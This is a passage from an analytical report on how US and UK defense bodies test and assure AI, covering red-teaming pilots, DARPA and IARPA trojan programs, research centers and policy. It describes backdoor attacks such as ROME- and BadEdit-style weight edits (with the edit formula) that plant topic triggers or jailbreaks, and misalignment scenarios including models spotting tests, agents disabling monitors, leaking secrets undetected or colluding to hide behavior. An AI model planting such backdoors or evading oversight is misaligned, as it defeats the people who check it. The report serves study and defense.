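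The exercise produced more than 800 "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The announcement doesn't define a finding, but "potential" suggests that these were suspected problems rather than confirmed errors. A finding might be a summary that left out an allergy, or a chatbot that gave men and women different advice for the same symptoms. The Pentagon confirmed that some findings concerned demographic bias but gave almost no other details.

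The total doesn't show how often the models failed, because the Pentagon didn't give the number of conversations. If the participants held 8,000 conversations, 800 findings would mean one for every ten, but if they held 80,000, it would be one for every hundred. Several people may also have reported the same weakness, and a list like this can include both clumsy wording and potentially fatal advice. Even if the rate were known, it would probably be higher than in normal use, because the participants were looking for failures.

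The findings could still be useful for testing later models, since a question that exposed a mistake in one model may expose the same mistake in another. The CDAO planned to turn them into benchmark data sets and to write a playbook so that other parts of the military could run similar exercises. However, outside researchers could not check the details for some time. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) described the study as still unpublished that November.

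### What a red team can establish

A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible. If the red team records exactly what it did, developers can reproduce the failure and test whether a fix works.

A red-team exercise that finds no failures proves much less. The rule of three doesn't apply, because red-teamers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random from real use. Thousands of attempts may all be variations on a few ideas, and they provide no bound on failures nobody thought to look for.

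Organizers' instructions partly determine what red-teamers look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying only the instructions and the model under attack. Properties of the instructions, such as length and whether they included examples, significantly predicted how often attacks succeeded. They conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that results are impossible to interpret without them.

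The medical pilot was well designed for finding missing allergies. But if a trojan had made one of the models give dangerous advice to patients from a particular regiment, participants would have found it only by happening to mention that regiment.

People also use "red-teaming" for different activities. In cybersecurity, a red team usually tries to break into a specific network, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the term is less clearly defined in AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialized form of the cybersecurity practice. A red team taking this approach might attack a military hospital's records system as well as its chatbot, since false records can make the chatbot's summaries false even if the model works perfectly.

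### GARD's attack tools and SABER's red team

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program (GARD) developed software for testing defenses against attacks on machine learning. Its testbed, Armory, lets researchers run a defense against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the result holds, as DARPA (2021) explained. Armory uses a code library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, that covers four kinds of attack:

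- **Evasion:** altering an input to fool a finished model.
- **Poisoning:** corrupting the data that a model learns from.
- **Extraction:** copying a model by asking it many questions.
- **Inference:** working out private facts about the training data from the model's answers.

GARD also released a data set for studying adversarial patches, printed patterns that confuse a vision system. The program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA gave some of its tools to the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Such tools are useful mainly because teams can run the same attacks and compare their defenses. But a defense that stops every attack in the library may fail against a new one.

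An attack that works in the laboratory may also fail on a battlefield, where the attacker can't control the light, the distance or the dust. DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program is meant to find out whether such attacks work there. Program manager Nathaniel Bastian said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers hadn't fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. For this reason, DARPA considers the security risks of battlefield AI systems "largely unknown".

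SABER is a 24-month program to build a model red team for the military. In a series of realistic exercises, the team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. These exercises are much closer to operational testing than the medical pilot was, but most of the systems are not chatbots. In both GARD and SABER, the attacker is an outsider. A red team that tries to blind a drone's camera wouldn't normally check whether the drone has learned the wrong goal.

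### Thirty days from release to use

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that makes speed the main priority (Department of War, 2026). The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and must make this ability a primary criterion when it buys models. The GenAI.mil platform is to offer leading models to all three million military and civilian personnel. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that can hold up new technology, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

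Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the United States can't fight with models that are months or years old. In his view, it learns faster by putting AI in soldiers' hands, collecting feedback within days and improving the AI before an enemy can adapt. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In remarks reported by Air University, an Air Force institution, he said the department now treats obstacles in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

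A new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, so a long review can leave people using the less reliable one. Feedback from the field also reflects the questions soldiers ask, which may differ from those in a benchmark, but it covers only the failures that users notice.

The strategy doesn't define alignment, so it isn't clear what Hegseth meant by it. The CDAO's lexicon defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behavior and outputs, according to *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Under that definition, a chatbot with an irritating tone and a model with a hidden goal could both be imperfectly aligned, so accepting the risk of imperfect alignment could mean accepting very different risks.

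A month is long enough for some useful testing. If ten clinicians each check 50 summaries a day for 20 working days and find no serious error in the 10,000 summaries, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. If military hospitals then used the model for 100,000 summaries a day, there could still be up to 30 serious errors daily. Testers would have to start again with the next model, and a month leaves little time for security approval or a field exercise like SABER's. Testers could start earlier if developers gave them access before release.

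Running automated tests on every new version of a model would catch known problems quickly, but people would still have to find new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the CDAO keep a shared collection of benchmarks, use them throughout a model's life, set safety thresholds for purchases, and add red-teaming before deployment.

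### Assurance in the June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI for all the national security agencies. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within the law.

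The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that also keeps working outside the conditions its designers intended. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to influence how a system works internally so that it pursues chosen objectives. Of the four terms, steerability is the closest to alignment. A model that only appeared to pursue its objectives during testing would not be steerable in this sense, but testers might not be able to tell.

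Part of the assurance pillar is about dependence on suppliers rather than model behavior. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the military from losing a tool during an operation. It could also mean that a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw has to get approval before fixing it.

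In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the memorandum puts deployment far ahead of independent testing. They object that it doesn't identify the office responsible for assurance, provides no money and requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

The text supports only part of this criticism, because it does assign some of the work. The defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days, until October 3, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. By the same date, the defense secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum calls for access to frontier models "without delay",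 but the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

Kane and Chaudhry are right about the funding. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on the four qualities, but makes developing these capabilities "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress would have to fund it. The same condition applies to a planned AI test range. The memorandum also doesn't name an office that must test each new model before people use it. Carrying out a test method hundreds of times takes far more staff than writing it.

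Two former officials have been more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the policy as requiring both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. He adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum's promises.

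### What operational testing should catch

An operational test examines a whole system, including its users, under realistic conditions. Such tests are meant to catch the kinds of failure involved in the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February 2026. The strike killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and its causes are disputed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also describes press reports that blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system that the US military used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon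 had not released its findings by late November.

Testing a model on its own would miss several of these possible causes. In an operational test, the team could leave an outdated database entry that lists a school as a military building and see whether operators working at wartime speed notice it. The team could also give some operators a confident but wrong recommendation and measure how many challenge it.

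Published figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has since narrowed.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half and gave it seven days to carry out the change. The office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programs. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks warned that cutting human testers before reliable automated tools exist could leave the military with neither. Kane and Chaudhry report that the CDAO's responsible-AI office took over much of the work in practice, then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order.

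The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's responsible-AI work in a report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. That month, the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That is one person for every 126 uses, although the armed services and other agencies are supposed to do most of the work.

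Those agencies were struggling to coordinate. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the department's responsible-AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. These answers show that the principles don't always reach the people who write requirements, though ten selected cases can't establish how common the gaps are among the 378. GAO recommended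 that the CDAO define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both.

Without independent tests, the military has to rely on companies' claims about their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that independently checking such claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

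### What Congress has ordered and proposed

Congress had already ordered some of the missing work in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. According to CNAS, the act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to form a senior committee on advanced AI policy. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before acquiring them, including commercial models for classified networks.

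The committee must write a policy for evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Pentagon owes Congress a report on its findings by January 31, 2027, Harper reports in DefenseScoop. Other deadlines have already passed. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had not established three things the act had authorized: a protected environment for testing AI, an evaluation team drawn from several offices, and a group to clarify who is accountable for AI oversight.

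Some senators want stricter rules. One bill would require realistic operational testing and a senior official's written approval for each use of AI for nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance or cyber operations, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026). A Senate committee also put detailed rules on military AI into its draft of the next defense authorization act, but the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

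The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that Congress has not written into law.

### Does any of this testing look for hidden goals?

The medical pilot looked for errors and bias, while GARD and SABER address external attacks. None of them was designed to test whether a model has a goal of its own.

Ordinary testing can still catch some misalignment. A medical chatbot that learned to please its users might tell worried patients that their symptoms are harmless. A doctor who noticed this would report it without needing to know the cause. Operational tests could reveal more, because people would see what a model does over a long task with realistic tools and data.

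Deceptive misalignment is harder to catch, especially as models get better at recognizing tests. CNAS cites two consecutive Anthropic models from 2025. On some misalignment tests, the older model showed signs of suspecting a test less than 10% of the time, and the newer one more than 80%. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the newer model misbehaved more often. Fictional patients are a sensible way to protect privacy, but they might also reveal to a model that nobody's health is at stake.

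CNAS recommends test environments that closely imitate military systems. The test range planned in NSPM-11 could provide them if Congress funds it. CNAS also warns against procurement rules that simply penalize a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning, because developers could respond by training the model to hide them.

Its most practical proposal is to have a red team play the misaligned model. For example, if an AI agent at a military headquarters can read and send email and edit software, the red team gets the same access and tries to leak a secret or insert a security hole without setting off an alarm. If the team succeeds, a misaligned agent might too. The exercise doesn't require an example of a misaligned model, and its results can't be skewed by a model that behaves well during testing. SABER's red-teamers would already have many of the necessary skills. But people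 work more slowly than an AI agent and may miss tricks that it would find, so a failed attempt would not prove that the safeguards are adequate.

Companies could also provide evidence from real use. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that these companies would have to disclose cases in which their models evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions nobody had asked for. They would have to report worrying behavior within seven days of determining that it is material, and a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering it.

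The bill mainly concerns spying and sabotage, but these disclosures could alert the military to misalignment that its own tests had missed. They would be most useful for behavior that leaves a trace, such as an agent disabling its own monitor. A company could not report an undiscovered security hole that its model had written into a customer's software.

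## The federally funded research centers that do the testing

Defense and intelligence agencies get much of their testing from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are laboratories or institutes that outside organizations run for an agency under long-term agreements. Two of TrojAI's four testing partners, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories, are FFRDCs. So is Los Alamos, the tester for IARPA's BENGAL program.

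### What sets these centers apart

Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) traces the idea to the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists quickly and many people thought its hiring was too inflexible. Because contractors run the centers, many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply. An agency may set one up only for a long-term need that neither its staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 of the 41 centers and the Department of Defense sponsors 10.

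An FFRDC has access to more information than an ordinary contractor, including sensitive government data and other companies' trade secrets. In exchange for this "special and unique access", as MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025) calls it, the center must be free of conflicts of interest and can't compete with industry for government work. A center that tests a drone's software therefore has no rival product to sell. An FFRDC's contract runs for up to five years, but the agency can keep renewing it. One Department of Energy laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

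The ban on competing doesn't cover the organization that runs the center. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, which helped test TrojAI's detectors. Other researchers at the university can still bid for defense money, and they have a team in BENGAL.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a university-affiliated research center (UARC), one of 15 sponsored by the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department. A UARC's long-term relationship with its sponsor and access to sensitive information are similar to those of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Unlike an FFRDC, it must belong to a university and include education in its mission. It also has more freedom to compete for contracts, and the Pentagon supervises it less closely than its FFRDCs, whose main sponsors must approve all work before it goes on contract.

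### Who did what in TrojAI

In TrojAI, universities and companies wrote the detectors, and the testers built the models and studied where the detectors failed. Reese and colleagues credit 36 testers: 12 from the Applied Physics Laboratory, 11 from NIST, seven from Sandia and six from the Software Engineering Institute. NIST, a federal agency rather than an FFRDC, ran the sealed tests. A researcher at the Applied Physics Laboratory had co-written the study behind the trigger made of lava squares. The Software Engineering Institute examined weaker trojans and trained the linear probes.

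The team built 19,264 models for the official rounds and kept another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to release. A simple image classifier took five to ten hours to train on a high-end graphics processor, so the 6,790 models in the image classification rounds would have taken one processor about four to eight years. A university group that depends on short grants would struggle to do this and then maintain the collection.

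The length of the program also let NIST repeat an analysis on newer models. In the February 2021 image round, a model's architecture hardly affected how accurately detectors classified it. In the September 2022 round, one team's detectors were right about 95% of the time on one common architecture and 67% of the time on another. Trojaned models with low accuracy were harder to detect in the first analysis but easier to detect in the second. The detectors, models and data had all changed between the rounds, so it isn't clear why the results differ. An agency that had paid for only the first analysis might have relied on results that were soon out of date.

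### A trojan that responds to a topic

The Software Engineering Institute also studied how attackers could plant trojans without retraining a model. It started with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from other researchers that changes a fact a language model has learned.

ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table. The layer represents a subject as a list of numbers, the key *k*, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. The result, *Wk*, holds information that the model associates with the subject. Suppose an attacker wants the key to produce a different result, *v*. In its simplest form, the edit replaces *W* with

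*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. A key at right angles to *k* gives the same result as before, because *k*ᵀ times that key is zero. ROME uses a refined version of this formula that does less damage to other facts.

The attacker finds *k* by running several texts about the subject through the model and recording the layer's activity. A program then finds *v* by adjusting the numbers in *v* until the model produces the output the attacker wants. BadEdit, an attack based on this method, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its success rate was often nearly 100%, and it barely affected the models' normal performance.

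BadEdit's triggers were unusual words. Keltin Grimes of the Software Engineering Institute and his colleagues showed that the key can stand for a whole topic, such as computer science. They also planted more complex effects than a fixed reply, including a jailbreak, in which a model complies with requests it would normally refuse.

This is more relevant to misalignment than most of TrojAI's official rounds, because a deceptively misaligned model's trigger would probably be abstract too. Researchers might be able to use the same method to plant a trigger such as "this looks like an evaluation" and test which detectors find it. But a trojan planted by editing a few weights could leave a much more concentrated trace than a goal that developed over a long training run.

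### A study of red-teaming

Anusha Sinha of the Software Engineering Institute and four others at Carnegie Mellon studied what organizations do when they say they have red-teamed a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and reviews the research literature and public comments to NIST.

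They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover or what organizers should report afterward. The choice of testers mattered a lot. Crowdsourced testers with little time tended to repeat attacks that worked easily, so risks that took more effort to explore could go untested. Experts usually had fewer limits on time and computing and could investigate in more detail. The organizers of only three exercises published examples of the harmful behavior they had found, and one of those three released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

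Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They propose questions for organizers to answer, such as which version of the model they are testing, what threat they have in mind, what instructions and resources participants get, and who will see the results. The Pentagon's announcement of its medical chatbot pilot, for example, didn't say which models participants had tested.

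The six exercises are not a representative sample. The researchers had to rely on what companies disclosed, and a company may test much more thoroughly than it publicly reports.

### MITRE's catalog of attacks

MITRE maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a free public catalog of attacks on AI. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as learning about a model, getting access to it or stealing data. It also includes case studies of real incidents and demonstrations.

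One case study is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. The company used ROME to make an open language model name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the model to a public website under a name closely resembling the original developer's. Someone who downloaded the altered model by mistake would have had little reason to suspect it, because it answered most other questions normally.

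A red team can use ATLAS as a checklist, and a company and a military laboratory can use it to describe the same attack in the same terms. But a catalog of known techniques can't show how likely an attack is or whether a particular system would resist it. ATLAS also assumes an attacker, so it has no obvious place for a goal that arose by itself in training. It could still help a red team play a misaligned agent, as CNAS proposed, because such an agent might use some of the same techniques.

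### Independent of vendors, dependent on sponsors

An FFRDC depends on its sponsor, though not on the companies whose products it tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs, provided technical analysis for the Pentagon's operational testing office. When Hegseth cut back that office in May 2025, he also ended its contractor support. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, IDA received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. IDA's president told staff that it could not sustain its current staffing. GAO later found that a work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted the testing office's access to data for about two months.

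IDA's finances were atypical of the sector. Pentagon-funded research spending at FFRDCs grew by 7.4% to $7.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Pentagon, spent $127 million more than the year before. Across all sponsors, however, research spending fell by about 2.4% after inflation. These totals cover every kind of research, so they don't show what happened to AI assurance spending.

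The Pentagon reviewed its research laboratories in 2026, including FFRDCs and UARCs. Officials visited 30 sites and found no case for merging or closing institutions, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. They recommended changing how the Pentagon funds and governs the institutions. They were more worried about the military's own laboratories, which had lost about 14% of their staff. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026) adds that some laboratories on military bases may lack a power supply stable enough to run AI.

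Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs, and it also caps the staff time that existing ones can spend on the department's work. According to Gallo, defense officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was well above the cap and that some work had to wait until later years. Such delays are a serious problem for AI testing now that the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

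Critics argue that companies could do more of this work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, judged that companies could provide most of the technical services that once only FFRDCs offered. It still saw good reasons to use FFRDCs in many cases, including those that involve conflicts of interest or access to competitors' confidential information. DARPA chose a company, Kitware, to lead testing for AI Quantified, so not every program needs an FFRDC. Using one is easier to justify when the test involves classified data or compares rival vendors.

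A center can be independent of vendors without being an independent judge of its sponsor's program. IARPA's program manager, the testers and the funded research teams wrote TrojAI's final report together. Outsiders can check some of their work, because the program published labeled models and opened its leaderboard to other teams. But GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of FFRDC policy didn't get yearly information on how well the centers performed.

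Frontier AI is difficult for these centers in other ways. They can offer better pay than the civil service, but they generally can't match the leading AI companies. Their special access to government and supplier data doesn't automatically include the inner workings of a commercial model. TrojAI's testers worked with open models, which they could retrain and examine internally. A tester who can only send prompts to a model can look for bad answers but can't use linear probes or weight analysis.

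### Do the centers study misalignment?

Some of the centers have studied misalignment, but it doesn't appear to be a main subject of their assurance work. In the clearest example, the TrojAI test team tried to make a "treacherous turn" develop in ordinary training but never succeeded. The team also began to look at groups of agents, which might coordinate to hide bad behavior or divide it up so that no single agent seemed suspicious. Reese and colleagues explain that this work was brief because the program had competing obligations. IARPA was paying for trojan detection, so it is not surprising that misalignment research had lower priority.

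Researchers at MITRE and the Applied Physics Laboratory wrote an assurance framework with the CDAO, and it doesn't have a separate heading for wrong goals either. These are only a few examples from 41 FFRDCs and 15 UARCs, and some of the centers' work is classified, so other centers may be doing more.

The test team's experience would be useful if a sponsor asked for research on finding hidden goals. Its members spent years building models with planted behavior and safely running other researchers' tools, and this research would require both. They would also need larger models, more realistic ways of producing bad goals, and a sponsor willing to pay for research that might find nothing.

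NIST could be one such sponsor. It houses the government's center for evaluating advanced AI and already sponsors the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs. Checking models for backdoors would fit that FFRDC's mission fairly well. Testing for misalignment that no attacker caused would be harder to fit under cybersecurity, and some critics already object when FFRDCs expand into new fields.

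## AI assurance in the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a single policy for all of the department's AI projects, from software that recognizes objects in surveillance footage to language models for personnel offices. The policy, officially Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), doesn't cover public search engines, predictive text on phones, or office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from their output is low. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for advice.

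### What a project team has to do

Suppose a team wants software that finds damaged bridges in drone footage. JSP 936 requires roughly the following:

1. Find out who is the Responsible AI Senior Officer for that part of the ministry, and get legal advice.
2. Assess the ethical risks, including who could be harmed, and give the project an overall rating.
3. Define the conditions in which the software should work, such as the weather and the type of camera, and set performance targets for them. Analyze how the software could fail and how an enemy could attack it, including by poisoning its training data.
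4. Keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for checks by an independent team.
5. Show that the software works across the defined conditions, including at their limits, and that it behaves safely outside them.
6. Monitor the software in use and test it again after each update. If it behaves unacceptably, withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The risk rating determines who must approve the project. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to a minister. Committees that oversee the whole ministry handle major risks, while moderate and minor ones stay with the organization in charge, such as the army. The rating describes the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards could rate its project too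 low and avoid senior review.

JSP 936 accepts that a neural network's individual decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing instead: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing is a reasonable safeguard against ordinary errors but a much weaker one against a trojan or deceptive misalignment.

The policy also allows a team to argue that its software is no riskier than the people it replaces. If human planners choose a dangerous route once in 1,000 times, about 3,000 trials without a dangerous route would show with 95% confidence that the software does at least as well. But equal average error rates don't mean equal risk, because a trojan could make every copy of the software fail at once, at a time the enemy chooses, while human planners are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

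The rule most relevant to trojans requires teams to document the origin of all training and test data, including third-party data, and to make sure that nobody has inserted vulnerabilities. A developer could do this for a small image classifier, but a company that trained a language model on much of the internet almost certainly couldn't. Teams that can't meet a requirement may instead assess and manage the extra risk, which the ministry calls tailoring, and they are most likely to need this exception for models whose data are hardest to check.

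### How the ministry has applied the policy

A cover note to JSP 936 describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reviews the first year. By October 2025, 17 organizations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the three armed services and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. These officers set up oversight and report on it every year, but they don't test or certify systems.

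The ministry judged its progress to be at a "formative stage" and named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Some of the 17 organizations were not yet using AI. The review doesn't give the number of AI systems in use, their risk ratings or any test results. It summarizes what the organizations reported about themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit like GAO's at the Pentagon.

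In 2026, the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a more practical handbook for people who build or supply AI. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and risks, and its step-by-step guide to gathering evidence and escalating problems. The handbook's part on law and ethics was still unfinished when he wrote. The ministry also has a toolkit for the ethical risk assessment, but it is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of discussion cards on military AI ethics.

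Suppliers may not yet feel much effect. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that contracts do not yet include the duty to keep monitoring a system. This matters because a model that passed its tests can perform worse six months later as conditions change, and the ministry may need the supplier's help to notice.

The AI Model Arena has gone from announcement to use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes it as a secure platform where suppliers can test their models on military tasks. It can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement*. In September 2026, the Defence AI Centre was using it for a three-stage competition on swarms of AI-enabled vehicles.

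The British company Advai built the Arena with the UK Ministry of Defence. According to a ministry notice, Advai also won the data science part of a ministry contract in December 2025, while the consultancy Deloitte won the AI assurance part. An American federally funded research and development center couldn't compete with industry in this way. The ministry would need to make sure that Advai never evaluates its own models or those of a direct rival.

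### Research at Dstl

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the ministry's research laboratory. Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a short introductory guide, explains that the assurance a system needs depends on how likely and how serious a failure is, how many systems are in use, and for how long. For example, if a drone's software fails once in 10,000 flying hours, ten drones flying for ten hours each have about a 1% chance of a failure, while a thousand drones flying for a thousand hours each will have about 100 failures.

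Dstl has paid Advai to develop printed patterns that confuse image recognition. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new military technology, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle completely. He said Advai can design the patterns without access to a model's internals and make them look like ordinary patterns. The account gives no success rates, including for real vehicles in changing light. The patterns exploit weaknesses that a model learned by itself, so they are closer to natural trojans than to planted ones.

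In another study, Dstl used methods from DARPA's In the Moment program to find out when military medics would let someone else make decisions for them. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the trial, which took place at two British bases in October 2025:

1. Medics worked through emergencies with many casualties, first at a desk and then in virtual reality. Their choices showed their priorities, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim.
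2. An AI system simulated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or differed from them.
3. Participants reviewed the simulated medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterward that it was an AI.

Dstl's account of the trial, published in March 2026, gives no results. It uses "aligned" and "misaligned" to describe whether the AI shares one person's priorities in cases with no correct answer. The trial measures whether people trust such a system, but not whether their trust is justified. If medics delegate more readily to an AI that appears to share their values, a deceptively misaligned system could gain their trust by imitating those values.

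Dstl also joined Australian and American forces in a trial in Australia to look for weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors, according to its *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. The trial's aim resembles that of DARPA's SABER program.

The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. It brings Dstl together with the intelligence agency GCHQ, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities including Oxford. The lab studies how hostile states could use AI in cyberattacks and how to protect AI systems from attack, so its work is closer to TrojAI's than to research on models with wrong goals.

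### A British defense against trojans in agents

TrojAI influenced research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which was not part of the program. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, said that one of the institute's conference talks relied on the program's data, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024), the institute's paper on the method in that talk, describes a somewhat looser connection, since the researchers trained their own agents in a simulated world from the study behind TrojAI's lava trigger.

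Vyas and colleagues wanted to protect someone who receives a finished agent and knows nothing about a possible trigger. They first tried an existing defense on the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks out tiles. The defense treats each screen as a list of numbers *s* and uses clean screens to find the main directions, *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, in which screens normally vary. It then shows the agent only the part of the screen that lies along those directions:

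*s*′ = (*s* · *e*₁)*e*₁ + … + (*s* · *e*ₖ)*e*ₖ

The defense removed a trigger made of a white square in the corner, because nothing normally changes there. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile. Tiles often disappear in Breakout, so the missing tile lay within the directions of normal variation, even though the game's rules made that particular gap practically impossible. The defense also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

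The researchers then looked for the trigger in the agent's internal activity instead of on the screen:

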